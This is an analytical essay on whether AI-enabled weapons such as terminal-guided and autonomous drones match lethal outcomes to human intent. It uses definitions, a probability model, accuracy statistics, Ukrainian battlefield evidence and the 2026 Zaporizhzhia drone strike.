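# Do AI-Enabled Weapons Bring Lethal Outcomes Closer to Human Intent?

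## What the claim says and how to test it

AI-enabled weapons, a term that here includes the systems that direct weapons, use software to do part of the work that soldiers once did. The software may steer a drone through the last part of its flight, recognise a vehicle in a camera image, or sort intelligence to find something worth attacking. Warships have long carried defences that detect and engage incoming missiles on their own, mostly by following simple rules. Machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, has widened the range of tasks that armed forces can hand over to software.

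A common argument is that AI-enabled weapons hit what people aim them at more reliably than older weapons do, but weaken the link between what a weapon hits and what anyone meant it to hit. Armed forces tend to emphasise the first claim. US planners expect AI to make precise strikes possible at long range, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. Humanitarian organisations emphasise the second. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, warns in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. Stop Killer Robots, a campaigning coalition, points to the period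 after activation in which such a weapon can apply force without anyone's direct approval.

Both halves can be true at once because they concern different stages of a strike. Precision is how close a weapon lands to its aim point, the exact place to which people or software send it. Intent concerns whether the intended target, the person or object that the people ordering the strike had in mind, was at the aim point. If the target was somewhere else, a more precise weapon will hit the wrong place more reliably than a less precise one.

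The second half also does not follow just because a weapon contains AI, since much depends on what the software does. For example, if jamming cuts a drone's radio link and the drone drops into a field, that is not what its pilot meant. Software that carries the drone on to the vehicle the pilot had already chosen brings the outcome closer to intent.

### Three kinds of system

With a remotely piloted weapon that has AI aids, a person watches the video feed, picks the target and decides to attack. Software may help with navigation or terminal guidance, the steering in the last part of the flight. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it uses AI for tasks like these.

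An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It compares what its sensors detect (heat, shape, speed, a radar signature) with a target profile, the features that people have set it to attack. It need not use AI, and some classifications include landmines. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that the US definition also includes weapons that an operator can override. United Nations diplomats have spent years on their own definition. In the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, they provisionally agreed that a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator has set its target parameters. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair (UN transcript, 2026).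 The agreed wording covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this is far too broad, because a weapon built only to destroy equipment can kill people with falling debris.

Britain's defence ministry took the opposite approach in 2017, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and stating that it had no fully autonomous weapons. It has since softened the definition. The 2017 version would have settled the argument about intent through wording alone, because any weapon that met it would understand what its users wanted, and the weapons that worry critics would not count as autonomous.

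A decision-support system is software that analyses intelligence and proposes or ranks targets for people, who decide whether to strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares these systems with autonomous weapons across a four-phase targeting cycle: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase, while decision-support systems can work in the second, third and fourth. Using decision-support systems to help set goals is probably still more a hope than a current practice.

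The most important difference here between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is who chooses the particular target. People using an autonomous weapon decide beforehand what kind of target it may attack and where ("vehicles of this type, in this area"), and the machine applies that decision to a particular vehicle. With decision support, a person chooses each target using what the software presents. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

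Critics often call all these systems "AI". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that an objection to one type may not transfer to another. The worry that people will offload the morally weighty choice of who might die applies most to software that nominates targets. For a drone with "last mile" autonomy, which finishes an attack within limits set by people, the concerns are mostly about reliability and mistaken targeting. Lundgren and Wood go further and would describe autonomy separately for each function in the military sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They argue that having a person find a target and a machine track it is much less troubling than the reverse. A single label such as "partly autonomous" would cover both arrangements and hide the difference.

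### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses different terms. A human "in the loop" must act before each attack goes ahead. A human "on the loop" watches the system and can stop it. When the human is "out of the loop", the system runs unsupervised after activation. These terms describe a person's role in an attack, but not what that person knows, how much time they have, or whether they can realistically refuse.

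The American Patriot air-defence missile system detects and selects targets. In manual mode an operator then decides whether to engage, while in auto-fire mode the system engages independently. Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot to argue that a system's category can depend more on its configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements than on its hardware. The same applies to decision-support software. An operator who is short of time, or who trusts the machine more than its accuracy warrants (a tendency known as automation bias), may approve whatever it shows them. The software then works as what they call a "de facto" autonomous weapon, although a human is formally in the loop. A ranked list also affects which potential targets the operator looks at, so it may narrow their choice before they make any decision.

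Someone outside the loop can have much more influence than that. Suppose an officer launches a missile that will pick its own target among ships. If she limits it to one class of warship, in an otherwise empty stretch of sea, for twenty minutes, she has determined nearly everything that matters about the outcome, but only if she understands both the missile and the area. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* makes that understanding a condition of control, and adds that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control when the weapon is used. Careful design of the missile would not make up for an officer not knowing that a ferry crosses that stretch every morning.

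Official usage does little to clear this up. The revised US doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is on the loop. When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements may be compatible, since the official was describing the present and "critical" is open to interpretation. But neither shows how much a particular person will shape a particular strike. Campaigners for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard, want more than a person's presence.

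### Whose intent, and what the law adds

"Human intent" also covers several levels. The highest is a political purpose, such as a government's aim of stopping an invasion. The next is commander's intent, the military term for a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, which subordinates fall back on when plans fail. In this example, it might be to keep an enemy brigade from crossing a river before morning. The lowest is the target an operator chooses, such as one vehicle carrying bridging equipment.

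A strike can succeed at one level and fail at another. The missile may destroy the vehicle as the operator intended, while the brigade crosses on a second, unnoticed bridge. Or the strike may stop the brigade but also kill the residents of a nearby apartment block, and the government may lose an ally it needed. Better guidance helps the missile hit the vehicle the operator chose, but it doesn't directly improve the commander's reading of the battle or the government's policy.

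A fair objection to the second half of the claim is that soldiers have always attacked people and things they could not individually identify. An artillery crew that fires at a map square does not know who is standing in it, yet few would say the deaths were unconnected to anyone's intent. Someone who sends an autonomous weapon against any tank in a valley also has an intent, though a general one. The useful test is whether each strike is one that person meant the order to cover. A strike on a tank whose crew is trying to surrender may not be, but the tank still has the shape and heat of a tank, and the ICRC doubts that machines can reliably recognise surrender. Blanchard and Bruun note that in a changing environment, or over a long deployment, a judgement that was sound at activation can also become obsolete before the weapon fires.

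International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three relevant duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require them to take feasible steps, before and during an attack, to spare civilians.

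Whether an attack matches intent is a separate question from whether it is lawful. A commander who deliberately and accurately bombs a market full of shoppers achieves the intended outcome and commits a crime. A lawful, careful attack can also have results that nobody wanted.

### A formula with four factors

To compare systems that do such different jobs, it helps to break a strike into steps and ask how often each goes right. A strike matches the intent behind it with probability

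**r × s × h × e**

The first factor, *r*, is the chance that the target record is right, for example that the building on the list is the headquarters the commander wants to destroy. For an autonomous weapon, the target profile and the permitted area take the place of the record. The second factor, *s*, is the chance that the person or system selecting the target picks what the record describes and not a similar building across the road. The third, *h*, is the chance that the weapon hits what it was sent against. The fourth, *e*, is the chance that side effects, including harm to bystanders, stay within what the people ordering the strike accepted. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone right, so the four can be multiplied even when the steps affect one another. After a strike such as the one on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children,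 investigators can ask which of the four steps failed.

These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Let *r*, *s* and *e* each be 0.95, and let better guidance raise *h* from 0.40 to 0.90. For simplicity, assume the weapon is equally likely to hit its target whether that target is right or wrong.

| Outcome per 100 strikes (invented numbers) | h = 0.40 | h = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome matches intent | 34.3 | 77.2 |
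| The weapon hits, but the target record was wrong | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| The record was right, but the weapon hits a wrongly selected object | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| The weapon hits the right target, with more side effects than the commander accepted | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| The weapon misses | 60.0 | 10.0 |

The match with intent more than doubles, from about 34% to 77%, which illustrates the first half of the claim. But the share of strikes that hit a wrongly recorded target also rises, from 2% to 4.5%. The less accurate weapon missed most of its targets, including most of those it should never have been sent against, so some of the bad records went unnoticed. Among the strikes that hit anything, the proportion that match intent is about 86% in both columns, and better guidance alone cannot improve it.

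The increase in *h* is invented but not far-fetched. The Kautilya School of Public Policy, drawing on 2024 Reuters reporting, cites one official's estimate that algorithms could raise the hit rate of small attack drones in Ukraine from 30–40% to as much as 80%. The estimate does not come from a controlled measurement.

Suppose the same wave of technology also makes target records worse, perhaps because software produces them faster than people can check them. If *h* stays at 0.90 and *r* falls to 0.80, the match with intent is about 65%, still nearly twice the original 34%. But 18% of strikes now hit a wrongly recorded target, nine times the original share. The weapons have therefore brought outcomes closer to intent if we measure only the match, but further from it if we count wrong targets.

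The formula leaves out the harm done by misses and the number of strikes. A warhead that misses its target still lands somewhere, so better aim may spare people whom stray weapons would have killed. The formula also gives only rates, but the number of deaths depends on how many strikes are carried out. Blanchard and Bruun warn that faster targeting decisions allow more attacks in quick succession. With the invented figures from the table, 100 strikes with the older weapon hit two wrongly recorded targets, and 1,000 strikes with the better one hit 45.

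## Hitting the point that was aimed at

The case for AI is strongest on *h*, the chance that a weapon hits what people sent it against. Armed forces can measure *h* on a test range, and it has risen enormously since the Second World War, mostly without AI.

### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the weapons land. The US Department of Defense's glossary defines it as an indicator of "delivery accuracy", so it covers the weapon's flight but not the choice of aim point.

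The simplest model assumes circular normal errors, which follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. The chance of missing by more than a distance R is then e^(−R²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation along any one direction. By definition that chance is one half when R equals the CEP, which lets σ drop out. The chance of landing within R becomes

**1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)**

For R = 10 metres, the formula gives these results:

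| CEP | Chance that one weapon lands within 10 m | Weapons needed for a 90% chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.7% | 333 |
| 30 m | 7.4% | 30 |
| 10 m | 50% | 4 |
| 5 m | 94% | 1 |

The number of weapons needed grows roughly with the square of the CEP. An attacker who cuts the CEP from 100 metres to 5 can therefore replace hundreds of bombs with one.

All this assumes that the weapons scatter around the target. A technical report from NSWC, a US Navy weapons centre, draws the circle around the average point of impact, which may be somewhere else. If someone enters coordinates that are 20 metres off, a weapon with a CEP of 5 metres has less than a 1% chance of landing within 10 metres of the real target. A weapon with a CEP of 20 metres has about an 8% chance, because its wider scatter sometimes carries it towards the target.

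### From bombsights to satellite guidance

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) traces a line from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War to today's computer vision. The Norden was a mechanical aid that calculated when to release a bomb. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found in 1945 that only about 20% of the bombs American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet (305 metres) of the aim point. If those errors had followed a circular normal distribution, the CEP would have been about 540 metres, and a single bomb would have had about one chance in 4,000 of landing within 10 metres of the aim point.

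Laser-guided bombs, which the United States used in Vietnam, steer towards a spot that an operator illuminates. In the late 1990s the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that fits onto an ordinary bomb, added satellite and inertial guidance, so the operator only had to enter coordinates. The US Air Force lists the JDAM's CEP as 5 metres or less with a satellite signal and 30 metres or less without one. By the formula, losing the signal could cut the chance of landing within 10 metres from 94% to about 7%.

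Jamming is therefore a cheap way to undo decades of progress, but it can be countered without AI. Russia fits its glide bombs with antennas that resist jamming, and Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) describes how the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua tried to measure the effect from satellite images. On one stretch of the front in June 2025, its journalists counted 704 craters, of which 285 lay outside open fields. That was 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected from random bombing. On another stretch, between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5.

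The method is indirect. The journalists did not know the aim points, and they compared two different places. Still, they credit the improvement to better antennas, which suggests that not every recent gain in accuracy is due to AI.

### Holding a target after the radio link fails

Small first-person-view (FPV) attack drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, who steers while wearing goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera. Hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Both armies in Ukraine also jam it, often with portable equipment that protects the vehicle or trench under attack. The link therefore tends to fail during the final approach.

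Terminal guidance by machine vision is meant to cover that gap. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes it in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and locks on to it. One algorithm then follows the marked object from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. If the pilot locks on before the drone enters the jammed zone, the drone can finish the attack without the link.

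This improves *h*, mostly because more drones reach the target at all, and the pilot still chooses the target. It doesn't necessarily make the drone land closer to an exact point. Bondar's interviewees expected hits within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone would probably hit a tank but perhaps not its weakest part.

The drawback is that once jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the target, as a pilot with a working link could. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, and the time between losing the link and impact is usually short. The loss of control matters more on long flights. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report on AI in drones and missiles, an expert warns that a system error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could put friendly forces or civilians in danger.

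### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

Bondar puts the success rate at around 10–20% for drones without autonomous navigation and 70–80% for drones with it. She bases these figures on agreement among several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies. She does not cite logged trials, and the companies have an interest in the answer. She also describes the gain as three- to fourfold, which fits only if the rate without autonomous navigation is near 20%, since going from 10% to 80% would be an eightfold increase.

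Few such drones existed at the time. Breaking Defense (2025) put AI-guided models at about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases. If commanders gave the new drones to their best crews or saved them for suitable targets, some of the difference would be due to the crews or targets rather than the software.

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) draws on more systematic records, although they cover only one drone team, working without AI guidance. Jajcay served on the team for six months as a volunteer in the Donbas. He counted a sortie as a success only if the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly and hit it, and the charge exploded. By that standard, 43% of sorties succeeded. When he included missions that the team declined beforehand because of weather, technical faults or jamming, the rate fell to 20–30%. Enemy jamming brought down 31%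 of sorties. In about 10% of sorties, the drone hit its target but the warhead did not explode, a failure that no guidance software would fix.

Jajcay's figures allow a rough check on Bondar's. If terminal guidance had turned every sortie lost to enemy jamming into a hit, his team's success rate would have risen from 43% to 74%, which is within her range. If the rescued sorties had succeeded only as often as the unjammed ones, it would have reached about 62%. Both calculations are generous, because they assume the pilot had already found the target when the link failed. Bondar's upper figure is therefore plausible, but a crew like Jajcay's would less than double its success rate. Much of the disagreement about how much AI helps comes from the choice of baseline. For instance, the official's estimate that the Kautilya School repeated starts at 30–40%.

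Accuracy on a test range is a poor guide to accuracy at the front. UNITED24 Media relays reports that the HX-2, an AI-guided attack drone from the German company Helsing, scored 17 hits in 17 launches at a German training area. In Ukraine, it hit its target in 5 of 14 cases, or about 36%, according to a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*, which summarises the German newspaper's investigation, lists unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls among the causes. Russian air defences were mostly not the cause.

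The samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 65% for the Ukrainian result and about 80% to 100% for the German one. Helsing disputes that the drone failed, saying that a unit that tested it at the front asked for more than 1,000 more and that military trials in three countries produced hit rates close to 100%.

Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026) covers the newest official test, held in September 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, gave seven manufacturers the same task. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. Each manufacturer had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed.

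The test is good evidence that the technology works on moving targets under common rules, which interviews could not provide. It is weak evidence about the hit rate, because a drone that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and the ministry gave no overall count of hits and misses. It is also unclear how much the pilots did. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) says that the drone had to lock onto the target by itself, while the ministry says that a human decides whether to use force. The test covered only guidance if a pilot marked the vehicle first, but it also covered recognition if the drone found the vehicle unaided, in which case it is less certain that a human chose the target.

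Use of AI guidance has grown quickly. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) writes that it spread among short-range FPV drones in 2025 and reached longer-range drones that attack supply convoys in 2026. He argues that it has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. The defence ministry reports that hits by AI-guided drones rose tenfold between January and September 2026. But that increase may reflect more launches, so it doesn't show that each drone became more accurate.

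The evidence supports a substantial improvement where jamming is the main cause of failure, but not a single multiplier that applies to every drone, crew and front.

### From better aim to fewer unintended deaths

In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with JDAM guided bombs, killing three people. The US government said its planners had meant to strike a Yugoslav arms agency but had located it wrongly, an explanation China did not accept. On the American account, the bombs' guidance worked, but the target's recorded location was wrong.

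Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and war, argues in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025) that when armed forces speak of precision, they almost always mean how reliably a weapon reaches its designated target. Improving a weapon's guidance cannot settle the separate question of whether that target was legitimate.

The US-led air war against the Islamic State, fought largely with guided weapons, provides some evidence for this criticism. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated strike sites in northern Iraq for the *New York Times Magazine* in 2017 and found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied one in 157, a rate about 31 times lower. Their sample covered particular areas and may not represent the whole campaign, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to sampling alone.

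Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the US military's assessments of reported civilian casualties between 2014 and 2018, and visited many of the sites. Suchman, summarizing this work, stresses failures to detect civilians, to investigate on the ground and to learn from mistakes. At the sites that Khan and her colleagues visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents but accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. In the military's own records, misidentification accounted for only 4% of cases. Better aim could not have prevented the deaths caused by misidentification, because the weapons hit people whom the attackers had mistaken for fighters.

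Watching a target for longer does not guarantee a correct identification either. In August 2021 a US drone crew followed a car through Kabul for hours before destroying it with a missile. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, had already found that drone strikes in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011 caused about ten times as many civilian casualties per strike as strikes by crewed aircraft. The two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions with differently trained crews, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the aircraft. But it is evidence against the assumption that a precise weapon and a good camera are enough to prevent civilian casualties.

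Defenders of precision rightly reply that misidentification causes only part of the harm. Many civilians die near a target that the attackers identified correctly, and aim matters a great deal in these cases. An army that needs 333 bombs to be fairly sure of hitting one building will destroy the neighbourhood around it, even if its intelligence is perfect. An accurate weapon can also carry a smaller warhead. The FPV drones that Jajcay flew carried at most 1.5 kilograms of explosive, whereas the bombs that take a JDAM kit weigh between about 225 and 900 kilograms. Better guidance can therefore raise *e*, the factor for side effects in the four-part formula, as well as *h*.

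How many lives this saves depends on what the precise weapon replaces. Fewer bystanders die if it replaces an artillery barrage on the same village, but if the commander would otherwise have held fire, every bystander it kills is an additional death. Jajcay's experience suggests that precise weapons often don't replace other fire, since most of his team's sorties went against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. Khan makes a related charge about airstrikes in the American campaign, that the system for assessing civilian deaths helped to "legitimize their expanded use". If strikes become more frequent, total harm can rise even as harm per strike falls.

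The hit rates from Ukraine cannot show whether terminal guidance reduces civilian harm, because they do not include harm to bystanders. Answering that question would require comparing the number of civilians harmed per intended target destroyed, with and without terminal guidance, in similar places.

Some advocates of military AI accept that identification is the larger problem. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said in 2021 that target misidentification was the biggest contributor to inadvertent attacks. He called it a moral imperative to pursue the hypothesis that AI would identify targets better than people do, though he said this was still "to be proven". Suchman regards the hypothesis as a leap of faith, because the software learns from the same categories and data that misled people. Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic security, cites a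 more practical test from the philosopher Jovana Davidovic, who argues that the moral difference depends on what works better, not on how far the operator is from the final decision. By that test, the case for AI depends on how often the software recognises the right target, and a hit rate for targets that pilots have already chosen does not measure that.

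## Letting the weapon recognise its own target

A pilot who locks a drone onto a vehicle has already decided which vehicle to hit. An autonomous weapon instead attacks whatever fits a description that people chose before launch. Whether the outcome matches their intent then depends heavily on *s*, the chance that the object the weapon selects is the right one.

### From an intention to a target profile

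For a drone with a camera, the target profile usually relies on a trained model. Developers collect and label pictures of a target, such as fuel tanks, and adjust the model until it gives high scores to fuel tanks and low scores to other things. Before launch, operators choose which class of object the drone may attack and the area it may search. In flight, the model scores what the camera picks up, and a score above a preset threshold triggers the attack.

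The recognition score reflects how closely part of an image resembles the training pictures, not the chance that the commander wants the object destroyed. Suppose an officer wants to destroy a particular fuel tank because it supplies an enemy battalion, and wants to do it now, while nobody is near it. A camera can show that something is a fuel tank, but not whom it supplies. The drone's instruction is closer to "destroy anything in this area that looks like a fuel tank", and it still applies when workers return to the tank.

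Designers could restore some of what the officer meant. A short time limit would roughly capture "now", and a second model could cancel the attack if it detected people near the tank. But that model would miss anyone under a roof, and an image doesn't show why the officer chose that tank.

Some developers want to reduce the soldier's part further. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, told the BBC in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a soldier will eventually just press a button in a phone app, and the drone will then find the target, drop explosives and assess the damage. A button press carries very little information, so anything else the soldier wants must already be in the profile.

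The same target profile can also carry very different risks in different places. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, gives the example of a weapon that circles over 100 square miles for 24 hours, looking for enemy tanks. If it finds one in an open field where fighting is under way, civilians are unlikely to be nearby. A tank in a city street matches the same profile, but attacking it could kill many bystanders.

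Trumbull also draws a legal distinction between objects that are military objectives by nature, such as battle tanks, and objects that become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, such as bridges and phone towers. An object in the second group can stop being a military objective while the weapon is in the air. A profile based on appearance therefore suits battle tanks much better than fuel storage, because the storage tanks at an army depot and a petrol station can look alike.

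### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that software on board the drone that killed them chose its final target. Kateryna Bondar, the researcher who studied terminal guidance in Ukraine, told the newspaper that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting.

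The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model made largely of foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that volunteers working in garages designed it and the Russian state later paid to mass-produce it. The ordinary version needs an operator and a radio link. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), the AI version uses only a camera and an onboard computer, so Ukrainian jammers have no link to cut.

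According to the investigators, people chose the petrol station, and the drone's software was meant to choose what to hit there. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian news outlet's summary of the investigation, explains that an operator programs the drone to fly towards a place such as a petrol station. As the drone approaches, its software looks for a type of object it can recognise, such as a propane tank, and aims for it.

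Ukrainian experts said the computer was not encrypted, so they could read its contents. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the developers had trained it to recognise and attack.

The drone crashed before reaching a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, also reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station.

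The deaths therefore seem to have resulted from a navigation failure, not a recognition error. A drone with no recognition software, flying to a stored location by the same method, could have hit the same wall. RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026) describes how Ukrainian drones also navigate by comparing roads, rivers and other features with what their cameras see, which does not require the software to choose a target. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the building and steered round it, so the lack of a pilot may well have mattered, but that is different from software mistaking a person or a flat for a propane tank. In terms of the formula, the drone failed on *h* and *e*, and the reports don't show whether it would have succeeded on *s*.

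If the drone had succeeded in blowing up the propane tank, which was close to an apartment building, it could have killed more people than it did by hitting the wall. People had chosen to send it to a petrol station in a city.

The evidence that the drone was autonomous is weaker than the evidence that it killed three people. Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the reporters' photographs showed its minicomputers. This establishes what hardware the drones carried but not what it did, since such a computer could also be used for navigation alone. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was piloting the drone by radio, but a drone without an antenna could be flying to fixed coordinates.

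The code is the best evidence that software chose the targets, and the public description of it comes from the Ukrainian side. The reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, and that none of them transmitted radio signals, come from the same side. The coverage also doesn't make it entirely clear which findings came from which drones. Tom's Hardware mentions modules from this attack and from intact test drones, while Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Even a complete copy of the code would show only what the drone could attack, not which object, if any, it had selected before it hit the wall.

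The account is still plausible, partly because Ukrainian warnings came before the deaths. Three days earlier, Levytska (2026) reported in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had seen the AI version arriving in large numbers. He had previously described an attack by a Molniya with no control antenna, but said then that navigation and target acquisition might become fully autonomous in the near future. This leaves some doubt about how much the first of these drones did by themselves.

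### Autonomous attacks before July 2026

A UN report suggested in 2021 that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed any deaths, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. The Ukrainian article also covers a 2024 test that only became public in 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to search a section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, with no video feed and no way for an operator to intervene.

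Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Nobody watched the attack, so the claim that the quadcopters killed the soldiers is inferred from what the crews found, and many other weapons were also killing people on that front. The later flights also couldn't show what the quadcopters flew past or attacked unsuccessfully. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* reports similar doubts from the technology site Ars Technica, which pointed out the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians and noted that nobody knows how the drones compared with human pilots.

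A profile that covers everything in an area can still match what a commander wants if only enemy soldiers are there. In this case, nearly everyone there may have been an enemy soldier. Kokhanovskyy said the method did not spread because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, though officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the rule.

Russia's V2U drone is a more sustained example. It was first used in combat in February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence said that June that the drone could search for and select targets itself. Its target profile consists of preloaded images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s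 best weapons*. All of these are military by nature, so in principle the V2U has a much better profile than a drone that looks for propane tanks.

CSIS judges that the V2U is probably fully autonomous, partly because the drones Ukraine recovered lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, however, describes a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. The modem may have been used only for navigation, but its presence makes it less certain that the V2U had no operator link than that the AI Molniya had none. CSIS also says that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. This doesn't contradict Bondar's description of the deaths in Zaporizhzhia as the first documented, because casualties include the wounded.

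More recently, Ukrainian forces also tested a fully autonomous system in attacks on fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

By late October 2026 Beskrestnov, now advising Ukraine's president, described dozens of attacks by autonomous Molniyas every day around Zaporizhzhia. He said in Glavcom's *Росія почала застосовувати дрони, які самі знаходять цілі* that the drones can follow a road and pick out military targets such as trucks and fuel tankers. Civilians also drive these vehicles, so a drone could recognise every truck and tanker correctly and still hit a delivery driver.

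### Rare targets and false alarms

Even when a target class is clearly defined, many of a model's alerts can be false if real targets are rare. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military vehicles. The model detects 90% of real targets and raises a false alarm for 1% of everything else. It will flag 9 of the 10 military vehicles and about 10 of the other 990 objects, so only about 9 of its 19 alerts will be correct.

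If *p* is the share of objects that are real targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

**pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)**

The same model gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
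| 10 | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

An autonomous drone attacks without anyone first sorting through the 19 alerts. The drone is usually destroyed in the attack, so it usually acts on only the first alert. In the example with 10 real targets, that alert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

With *r* and *e* at 0.95 and *h* at 0.90 as before, but *s* at 0.48 instead of 0.95, about 39% of strikes match intent under the formula. Better guidance keeps this slightly above the 34% for the old, inaccurate weapon with a person choosing the target. But the drone hits an object that nobody meant it to attack in 45 of every 100 strikes, compared with about two for the old weapon.

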